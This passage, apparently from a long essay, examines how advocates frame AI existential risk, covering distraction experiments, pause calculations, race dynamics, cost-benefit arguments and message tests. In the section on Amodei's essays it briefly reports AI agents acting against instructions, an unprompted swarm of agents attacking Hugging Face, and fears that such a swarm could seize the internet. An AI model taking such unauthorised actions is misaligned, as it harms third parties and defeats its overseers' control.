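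Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was in the next ten years, and how much each would matter. The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

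| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these figures is negative, whereas most would be if the warnings had distracted people. That one fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only result that remained clearly significant was the increase of 0.18. Participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

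These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about extinction must mean less about everything else. But rating two dangers separately doesn't force anyone to choose between them, and Coleman and colleagues found that preventing extinction looks much less urgent when people have to rank it against everyday issues. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

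Much of the objection concerns institutions, which these experiments did not study. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a minister who sets up an office for catastrophic risk may have no staff left to investigate biased hiring software. Newspapers and funders face similar limits. Testing for distraction in institutions would require tracking budgets, appointments and laws over time and estimating what would have happened otherwise.

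Funding shows how hard that estimate is to make. By the end of 2021, the American foundation Open Philanthropy had given about $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, including some that were not existential. This took a great deal of money from research on algorithmic discrimination if the foundation's donors would otherwise have funded that research, but none if they would have bought malaria nets or invested in companies.

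Price thinks governments should deal with both kinds of risk together, since both require rules for the same companies. He cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology now can severely limit later choices. A law that lets outside experts inspect AI systems could help find both prejudice and dangerous abilities. Such measures do not remove every conflict over money, but advocates who support them give critics less reason to see concern about extinction as a rival cause.

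### A glorious future as a reason to hurry

Another objection is that people can use descriptions of how good the future could be to argue for faster and riskier progress. They could cite Bostrom's calculation in *Astronomical Waste* that every second's delay in settling the galaxies means a vast number of people will never live.

He still put safety first, because a delay loses only a small part of the future. With a billion years available, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion. Assuming more lives per second does not change this result, because it increases the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion.

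People who count only those alive today have much more reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If an advanced technology would end disease and ageing for everyone alive when it arrived, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. That is millions of times more than Bostrom's calculation requires. Bostrom made a similar case in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only existing people. He found that they might rationally accept a high risk of catastrophe, since they will otherwise die. Under many assumptions, however, he favoured a short pause before full use of the technology.

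The prospect of a vast future can still support developing AI quickly if delay has other dangers. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, or one in 100,000 per year. If AI would remove that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least one in 100,000. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Cremer and Kemp point out that techno-utopians treat a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe, which makes stopping a dangerous technology look almost as bad as letting it kill everyone. They think governments have more freedom than this suggests, and cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using weather modification as a weapon.

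Advocates of rapid AI development often leave out such calculations. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He looked forward to a population of 50 billion or more on Earth, and many more people on other planets, but listed existential risk among the ideas he thought were holding humanity back. Someone who shares his hopes for the future has even more reason to avoid extinction, unless the risk is negligible or delay would make it worse.

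A great prize can also encourage rivals to compete. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. People who believe they must win may neglect safety and refuse to cooperate, and so create the race they feared. An actual race could also lead to conflict or leave the winner with too much power.

Suppose two companies each value a future they lead at 100, one their rival leads at 50, and extinction at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of extinction is 10%, so each can expect 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. If one neglects safety while its rival stays careful, its chance of winning rises to 90% and the risk of extinction to 20%. It is tempted to do this because it can then expect 0.8 × 95 = 76. But if both neglect safety and the risk stays at 20%, each again has an even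 chance of winning and can expect only 0.8 × 75 = 60.

Multiplying all these values by 10¹⁶ would not change either company's decision. Each is tempted to neglect safety because it thinks the future would be much worse under its rival. If the companies valued a future their rival led at 95 instead of 50, they would no longer gain by neglecting safety. Advocates who describe a wonderful future can therefore reduce the danger by presenting it as one everyone would share, rather than as a prize for whichever company or country arrives first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly recommended describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

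The dispute over speed reached the heads of AI companies and governments in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent evaluators inside companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month. President Trump, by contrast, promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

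A five-week pause would use up about one ten-billionth of Bostrom's billion years. But companies that pause risk more immediate losses, such as customers and investors moving to a competitor, and the size of the future does not protect them from those losses.

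## Arguing from present lives instead

Advocates could avoid many of these objections by never mentioning a vast future. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill people alive today, and almost everyone wants to prevent that. But some measures against extinction do little for people alive today, and they are hard to defend without mentioning future generations.

### Reasons people already have

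Baum asks which measures against the main threats to civilisation need the argument from the size of the future. He cites a study as evidence that this argument leaves many people unmoved. Its participants discounted lives saved 20 years from now by 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years from now by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. People can discount much less when asked in other ways. Coleman and DeSteno's participants pledged only 6% less to help people 200 years away.

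Baum found that only a few of the threats, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, belong entirely to the far future. The rest could strike soon, so preventing them would protect people now alive or their children. He doubted that this would always be enough to motivate action, because people often care little about a disaster even a few decades away. He therefore also looked for benefits unrelated to catastrophes, which climate researchers call co-benefits. For example, someone might stop driving to work because they hate the commute, and cut their carbon emissions without meaning to.

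Governments can also build prevention into work they are already doing, which disaster planners call mainstreaming. A town redrawing its urban plan anyway can allow for storm surges at little extra cost. Better public health services would help in an ordinary flu season as well as in a pandemic that threatened civilisation.

The table is adapted from Baum's summary. The last column gives examples of measures so costly that perhaps only the far future could justify them.

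| Threat | When it could happen | Other benefits of prevention | Costly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Money, health, happiness | The most aggressive cuts in pollution |
| Emerging technologies | Near future only | Control of other technological risks | Giving up the technology |
| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Money, less small-scale violence | Disarmament that leads to more small wars |
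| Pandemics | Near or far future | Better public health | Aggressive quarantine |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Protection from smaller disasters | Advanced refuges |
| Physics experiments | Near future only | Money | None |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Science, entertainment | None |
| Unknown threats | Near or far future | Protection from other risks | Supplies sent into space that return much later |

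Some of the costly measures are extreme. Aggressive quarantine, for example, could mean permanently blockading islands such as Japan and Britain so that some people would escape any pandemic. Baum recommends starting with measures that people would want anyway.

He concluded that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future. His survey makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because he didn't estimate how much risk each measure would remove. The measures with the most co-benefits might be the least effective. For example, if giving up some technology were the only reliable protection from it, general rules for new technologies would leave most of the danger in place.

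Baum still thought the far future could inspire some people, either analytically or emotionally. Analytical inspiration comes from working out how to do the most good, as Bostrom did. Emotional inspiration comes from horror at the thought of human extinction, as in Schell's book, or from the sense of purpose people find in contributing to something larger than themselves. Baum was wary of relying on analysis. He pointed out that economists had spent decades calculating the best carbon tax, while most of the world had no carbon tax.

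### A cost-benefit case for governments

People who don't care about the far future may still want their government to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using cost-benefit analysis, in which governments fund a measure if its benefits, valued at what citizens would pay for them, exceed its costs. American agencies already have to use this method for major regulations.

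Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the risk is the same in every decade, this comes to about 1.85% over the next ten years. Assuming a catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

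Shulman and Thornley recommend measures that include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Together these would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

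To compare this benefit with the cost, Shulman and Thornley need a dollar value for preventing a death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 ranged from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and Shulman and Thornley use the lowest.

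| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | About 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The last step discounts later benefits at 7% a year, the highest rate that American regulators use, and assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and all the benefits arrive at the end. The package is still worth $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans who are already alive, so its benefits exceed its cost even without counting anyone born later.

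Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The result depends on the reduction in risk, which they judge plausible but do not derive. The package would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But the total risk for the decade is only 1.85%, so a reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of it. Someone who thought the total risk was ten times lower would need the package to remove a third of it just to break even.

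Biosecurity takes up about 94% of the budget, and much of that spending can be justified separately, with less reliance on forecasts. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biosecurity measures would cost. AI safety gets only about $10 billion of the budget, although AI makes up more than half of the estimated risk.

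Ord raised several doubts about the calculation when he commented on a draft. A package that passes a cost-benefit test on average may contain parts that fail it, and officials dislike basing large budgets on speculative estimates. The case is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has a fifth of the population and, by Ord's estimate, puts about a fifth of the value on a statistical life, so the same package would have a benefit-cost ratio about 25 times lower there. A ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8.

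Thornley answered that smaller countries could share the costs. Ord pointed out that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined.

### Overshooting

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments cannot base their policy on the size of the future, because that argument would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, and build underground colonies whose residents never had contact with the outside world. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon vote it out.

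They think little would be lost by spending only what cost-benefit analysis supports. The best measures against extinction also save many people now alive, so they would already have funding, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the first chance would lower the total to 0.5%. A monitoring network that halved the second chance would do the same on its own, but if added after the research, it would lower the total only from 0.5% to 0.25%.

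Ord replied that extinction is especially bad on many moral views that don't require extreme sacrifice. Someone might see humanity as a partnership going back 10,000 generations, and think it would be terrible to belong to the generation that ended it. This person has a reason to do more than cost-benefit analysis would justify, but no reason to ruin people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk. People who count everyone equally, whenever they live, can also believe in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risk was about 1% of the world's income.

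Thornley accepted that these views need not overshoot, but objected that they give a government no way to decide when to stop. On the cautious figures in the table, a measure that costs $1 billion is worth funding if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 1.5 in a million. Respect for a chain of generations does not provide such a threshold.

Ord also doubted that this reasoning would win political support. He wrote that cost-benefit analysis may sway civil servants who have to apply it but has little influence on voters and elected politicians, and that many people find it boring or even repellent. Concern for future generations, by contrast, can be popular. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for what governments should fund, and that advocates could use other reasons, including longtermist ones, to win funding for measures that meet it.

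This answer largely settles their disagreement, because a rule for spending money does not have to work as a slogan. Neither cited a test of how voters respond. Ord's doubts about cost-benefit language fit the finding by Coleman and colleagues that training people in expected value did not change their priorities.

### Who does the work

Self-interest gives people a reason to want a safer world, but a much weaker reason to work for one. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 people lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. At $7 million per life, one person's contribution is worth about $2.3 billion to all Americans but only $7 to that person, which is too little to motivate someone who considers only their own safety to take the job.

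Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could fill this gap because they are willing to make sacrifices for other people. They could publicize the danger and press governments to adopt measures that benefit everyone. An advocate might therefore be motivated by the distant future but talk to voters only about their own lives. This would not require deception as long as both reasons were true and she did not hide the one that motivated her.

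Concern for strangers alive today could also motivate this work. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 living people on average, which is more than most people save in their careers.

### "You and everyone you know"

In 2022 effective altruists were increasingly using longtermism to introduce their work to outsiders. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was a mistake in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and concluded that AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with "everyone you know". Advocates often began instead by asking whether people in the year 30,000 mattered as much as people today. Alexander wrote that this was an inefficient way to warn someone of a danger to their own life, even if advocates could eventually win the argument.

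Alexander thought that caring about the distant future rarely changes what people should do. To find a case where it does, he had to invent a choice in which a donor could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a 1% chance of a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. Nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, though.

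Alexander also compared the cost-effectiveness of existential risk work with that of other charities. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 present lives, which effective charities could save for roughly $30 million. He guessed that spending $30 million on existential risk would reduce it by much more than one in a million. If he was right, even donors who ignore the future should give to this work.

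Talking about immediate danger also focuses disagreement on the facts. A sceptic who hears "this could kill you" will ask whether the danger is real, which an advocate needs to answer anyway. Talking about the year 30,000 may instead start a long debate about moral philosophy. Alexander exempted philosophers from his advice, since people whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill agreed that the danger matters enormously even to people who care only about the next 20 years, but he wanted advocates to try both messages and see which worked for which audiences. He wrote that listeners to two similar podcasts can react quite differently to the same idea, and that people who have thought about a subject for years find it hard to imagine hearing about it for the first time.

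His main worry was that people who accept a measure for the wrong reason may later do the wrong thing. Someone who gives up beef for their health might eat more chicken, so more animals suffer. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s turned many people against a clean source of energy. Similarly, someone who hears about AI only as a matter of their own survival might accept a small risk of death for a chance of a much longer life, and want companies to go faster. And if AI progress slowed, people recruited with warnings of imminent death might leave, believing they had been misled.

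Co-benefits have the same problem. A city that closes its roads to cars to give people cleaner air has no reason to care whether the cars' emissions move elsewhere. Advocates can safely use such reasons to argue for one specific measure, but less safely when they want people to keep choosing well as circumstances change.

Some of the others who replied questioned whether personal danger is the easier message. One, who often talked to newcomers, found that they took longtermism seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them. Another thought that listeners treat a risk of 1%, or even 10%, as zero, so he converted the risk into deaths per year. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a century, it kills seven million people a year on average, about 17 times as many as malaria. At 1% it kills 700,000 a year, still more than malaria. But these are averages over a century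 in which AI most likely kills nobody, so a listener may object that malaria is killing children now.

### Tests of names and messages

MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. He said educated members of the public responded about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. The three most successful messages were that after Covid-19 we should prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future, that people's children or grandchildren might well face a disaster, and that later generations should have a good future. One reader of the exchange objected that two of these stress danger more than the future, and asked for the data, which he could not find on the organisation's website.

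Rethink Priorities later published three more tests in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In the first, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked various causes, each with a more moderate or more controversial description. People usually preferred the moderate one. But they liked preparing for pandemics about equally whether the description mentioned strengthening health systems or man-made diseases that could destroy humanity. Mentioning an existential danger did not seem to put people off, at least for this cause.

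In the second study, about 2,100 American adults saw the names of several ideas, their descriptions, or both. Longtermism was the least popular in every version, and people chose it most often as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a name, and in the earlier tests people had also preferred "global catastrophic risk" to "existential risk".

The third study asked about 1,200 British adults to rate ideas with both a name and a description.

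| Idea | How much people liked it |
|---|---|
| AI safety, pandemic preparedness, global catastrophic risk reduction | Most |
| Effective altruism, effective giving, action on climate change | Slightly less |
| Longtermism | Much less |

The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. Longtermism also ranked last among the topics people wanted to learn more about. Younger people disliked it less than older people did.

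These results support Alexander's advice about the word "longtermism", but they are weaker evidence on whether to stress the future. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while that of longtermism made an abstract moral claim about people "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People may have preferred concrete dangers to abstract principles. The term "long-term risk" had done well in the earlier tests, so part of the problem may be that "longtermism" sounds like an ideology. Rethink Priorities warns that particular longtermist arguments could still be popular.

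None of the descriptions told people that they might die, so the tests also did not compare Alexander's preferred message with a longtermist one. And people who like an idea may not act on it. The tests do support MacAskill's claim that nobody can predict which messages will work. Before the results came out, people bet on six of them in online prediction markets, and the favoured outcome was wrong in four.

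Warnings of death may also be too remote for many audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction by AI have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Lost jobs, damaged relationships and poorer mental health are easier to imagine, and concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about those. The paper reports that message tests with 1,063 people support this view.

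They work for advocacy and communications groups, so they know the practical problem well but have a professional interest in the answer. Campaigners who follow their advice also face MacAskill's objection. A voter who worries about losing her job to AI may be satisfied with unemployment insurance, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. A law requiring companies to test their systems before release could help with both concerns, but campaigners would have to ask for that law specifically.

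### What present lives leave out

An argument from present lives gives little reason to prefer preventing extinction to preventing a disaster that almost everyone dies in. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes in a world of eight billion people:

- The first lowers the chance of a war that kills 99% of people by 1 percentage point, which saves 79.2 million lives on average.
- The second lowers the chance of a plague that kills everyone by 0.9 points, which saves 72 million.

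If only present lives count, the government should prevent the war. If future lives count too, and the survivors of the war would rebuild, preventing the plague is far better. Many voters would not object to preventing the war instead, since most people in Schubert and colleagues' control groups did not find extinction uniquely bad.

Real budgets involve similar choices. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect nuclear risks to rank higher in a cost-benefit analysis than they would for a longtermist, and AI and pandemics to rank lower.

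Arguing from present lives weakens the case for refuges the most. These are large shelters whose occupants would survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose a refuge holds 1,000 people and there is a 1% chance that a disaster kills everyone outside. The refuge would save ten present lives on average, worth $70 million at the lowest official value of a life, but supporting that many people for years would probably cost far more. Yet those 1,000 people could decide whether humanity has a future. Food reserves are easier to justify from present lives, because they could keep a large part of the population alive after a nuclear war.

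Concern for present lives also gives little reason to worry about dangers that harm people only much later. MacAskill's example is a world where humanity controls advanced AI but uses it to make bad values permanent. People alive today might live comfortably in that world, and their descendants might never be able to change it. Similarly, people who care only about their own lifetimes want existential risk to be low for the next few decades, but the largest estimates of the future's value depend on keeping it low for thousands or millions of years.

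Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for such protection if they want it. Governments sometimes count what people would pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

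They encourage longtermists to raise this sum by making their case to the public, and are hopeful because a reminder of the long-term future changed people's answers so much in the survey by Schubert and colleagues. But those participants did not have to pay anything. A better guide would be a survey that asked people how much more tax they would pay for a refuge, with and without telling them about the generations who might descend from its occupants.

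## Presenting the danger and the promise together

Most advocates describe both a danger and a future worth protecting. That future might be a longer life for people now alive or a civilisation that lasts a billion years. Advocates differ in how much they say about the danger and about the future, and in what they ask people to do.

Six texts published since 2020 cover much of the range. The oldest is Ord's book *The Precipice*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote three essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about the good AI could do, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), about its dangers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), about slowing down. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

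| Text | Danger | Promise | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | About a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century | A very long future, perhaps across the galaxy | Careers, donations, public discussion, more government spending |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI risks, mostly left to other writing | Great progress against disease and poverty within 5–10 years of powerful AI | That experts work out a better picture |
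| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | AI kills everyone | Little beyond survival | An international ban on building superintelligent AI |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Five kinds of AI risk, including loss of control and terrorism | A "hugely better world" | Honesty about the danger, limits on chip exports, modest regulation |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI progress that outruns human control | A "dramatically better future" | US support for an international effort to make slowing down possible |
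| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | AI that speeds up its own development, and agents that act against instructions | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | Outside evaluators, then national and global coordination |

### How much of the future to describe

Ord gives several reasons to prevent a catastrophe: the people it would kill, the generations it would keep from being born, what we owe our ancestors, the recklessness of taking such risks, and the chance that humanity is the only intelligent life in the universe. Someone who doubts that unborn people count can still accept the other reasons. Ord explains the risks and what people could do about them before ending with a chapter on humanity's potential. Research on hope suggests that this order may help, because readers already know of some routes to the future he describes.

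Amodei also believes the future could be extraordinarily good, but he describes much less of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he gave four reasons for having written mostly about risks. He thought market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people could still change the risks. He didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own product, and he disliked leaders who talked like prophets. He also thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel made the subject seem like a fantasy for a small subculture.

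That last reason counts directly against the argument from the size of the future. The largest estimates of future lives depend on settling space and creating digital minds. Amodei left both aside and wrote about disease, mental health, poverty, peace and work. He still made an enormous promise, but people alive today might see it come true. He gave no evidence that talk of space puts readers off, although longtermism's low ratings in Rethink Priorities' surveys are consistent with his impression.

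Amodei also wrote that fear is not enough and that "we need hope as well". By Snyder's definition of hope, the essay gives readers a goal but few ways to pursue it. Amodei's point about market forces makes this harder to fix, because if the benefits will mostly arrive anyway, the main thing readers can do to secure them is help prevent a disaster first.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal mainly to concern for people alive now. Their title says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, readers and everyone they know will die. In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky had warned readers against lying about the odds, and the title states plainly what he and Soares believe. But it leaves readers more they can do than that post did, because the disaster depends on someone building the technology. Governments could agree to forbid it, and readers could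 press them to do so.

Amodei thinks some warnings of this kind backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. By his account, sensational voices dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, called for extreme measures without enough evidence, and caused a political backlash. He may be right, but governments could have lost interest in AI risk for other reasons. He acknowledged one himself, writing that even simple restrictions are hard to pass with trillions of dollars a year at stake.

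His own essay is also alarming. He asks readers to imagine advising a government on how to respond if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI as human may make speculative dangers more vivid, but that researchers still need to establish its effect. The comparison gives officials a familiar kind of threat to consider. It may also lead them to expect AI to have human motives, although Amodei warns that the geniuses could be "strange and alien".

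### From warning to request

Amodei's request changed greatly within eight months. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian governments would carry on. He thought only slight moderation was possible. If democracies denied their rivals advanced chips, they could use the lead to build AI more carefully.

In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

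He also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so nobody knew what to do with the extra time. By 2026 researchers could study that behaviour directly, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He now had a recent example of the threat and, for efficacy, a reason to believe that the proposed action would work. Anthropic also committed to the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

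*Pacing the Frontier* asks for less. It calls on the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI researcher John Schulman signed the statement but wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. The statement has one sentence about the promise of AI, then warns, without mentioning extinction, that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

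This modest wording probably made the letter easier to sign. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, did not mention extinction in her comment. She wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately, and that a race without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest stands in the way. Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. However, their support committed them to little, since building the means to slow down does not oblige a company to use them. The letter also proposed nothing that ordinary readers could do.

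A promise can also put off people who think it is meant for someone else. Amodei told readers that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead in AI, which might reassure officials in Washington. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Each government seems to have taken the message to be about the other country rather than about a shared danger.

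Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts rather than argues that everything will go well if people do their jobs.

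An opening like that may make readers feel more able to help, because it tells them that their choices determine the risk. But it also tells them that careful companies can make the risk very small, which may reassure them. In Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, good news about carbon emissions made participants less motivated.

### The writers' interests

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sells the technology he warns about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already confidentially submitted draft documents for a share sale.

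These interests could distort both parts of the message. Talk of curing diseases makes the product sound valuable, while talk of its dangers makes it sound powerful. Rules that slow everyone down could also protect whichever company is ahead. On the other hand, a slower pace could reduce Anthropic's sales, and warning that a product might cause a catastrophe could deter cautious investors. Amodei anticipated part of the concern about distortion in 2024, when he wrote that companies praising AI can seem to be distracting people from its downsides.

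Readers can't determine his motives from the essays, but they can check what the company does. Anthropic says it has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised to let in. Karpf's larger question is whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and that question remains even if every company executive is sincere.

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also earn their living from AI, and many probably own shares in the companies they work for. Yudkowsky and Soares instead have a book to sell, and their institute, MIRI, depends on donations from people who take the danger seriously.

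### Improving futures that are already good

All six texts treat catastrophe as the main obstacle to a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, where MacAskill works, argues against relying on this approach. It criticises Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

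Maxipok would work well if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best one possible, because avoiding catastrophe would secure nearly everything that matters. The essay argues that many futures could fall in between. For example, a dictator with permanent power over the world could make it terrible, wonderful or anything in between, depending on their goals.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use a biological weapon to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasted. If a future without that government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected values are:

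- without the world government, 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- with the world government, 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Following maxipok would mean choosing the government because it prevents extinction, even though that choice makes the expected future worse. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk above 5%.

Forethought therefore wants people to work to improve the future as well as prevent catastrophe, in line with the idea of existential hope. Governments could require countries to renew important treaties periodically, for example, or temporarily forbid anyone from claiming resources in space. They could also stop a single company or country from controlling the most advanced AI.

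This gives advocates actions to link to the promise itself, since people can work to make the future good as well as to survive. The essay describes one appealing future, in which 100 billion happy people are free to live as they like, there is no war and the natural world has been restored. It uses this example to explain a view it later questions, that a future can be nearly as good as possible without filling the galaxy. Advocates could still use the example to describe a wonderful future without digital minds or astronomical numbers.

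The approach has a political drawback. People who agree about extinction still disagree about religion, freedom, equality and who should hold power. A campaign that stresses improving the future has to address those disagreements earlier, something Cremer and Kemp hoped extinction researchers could avoid.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

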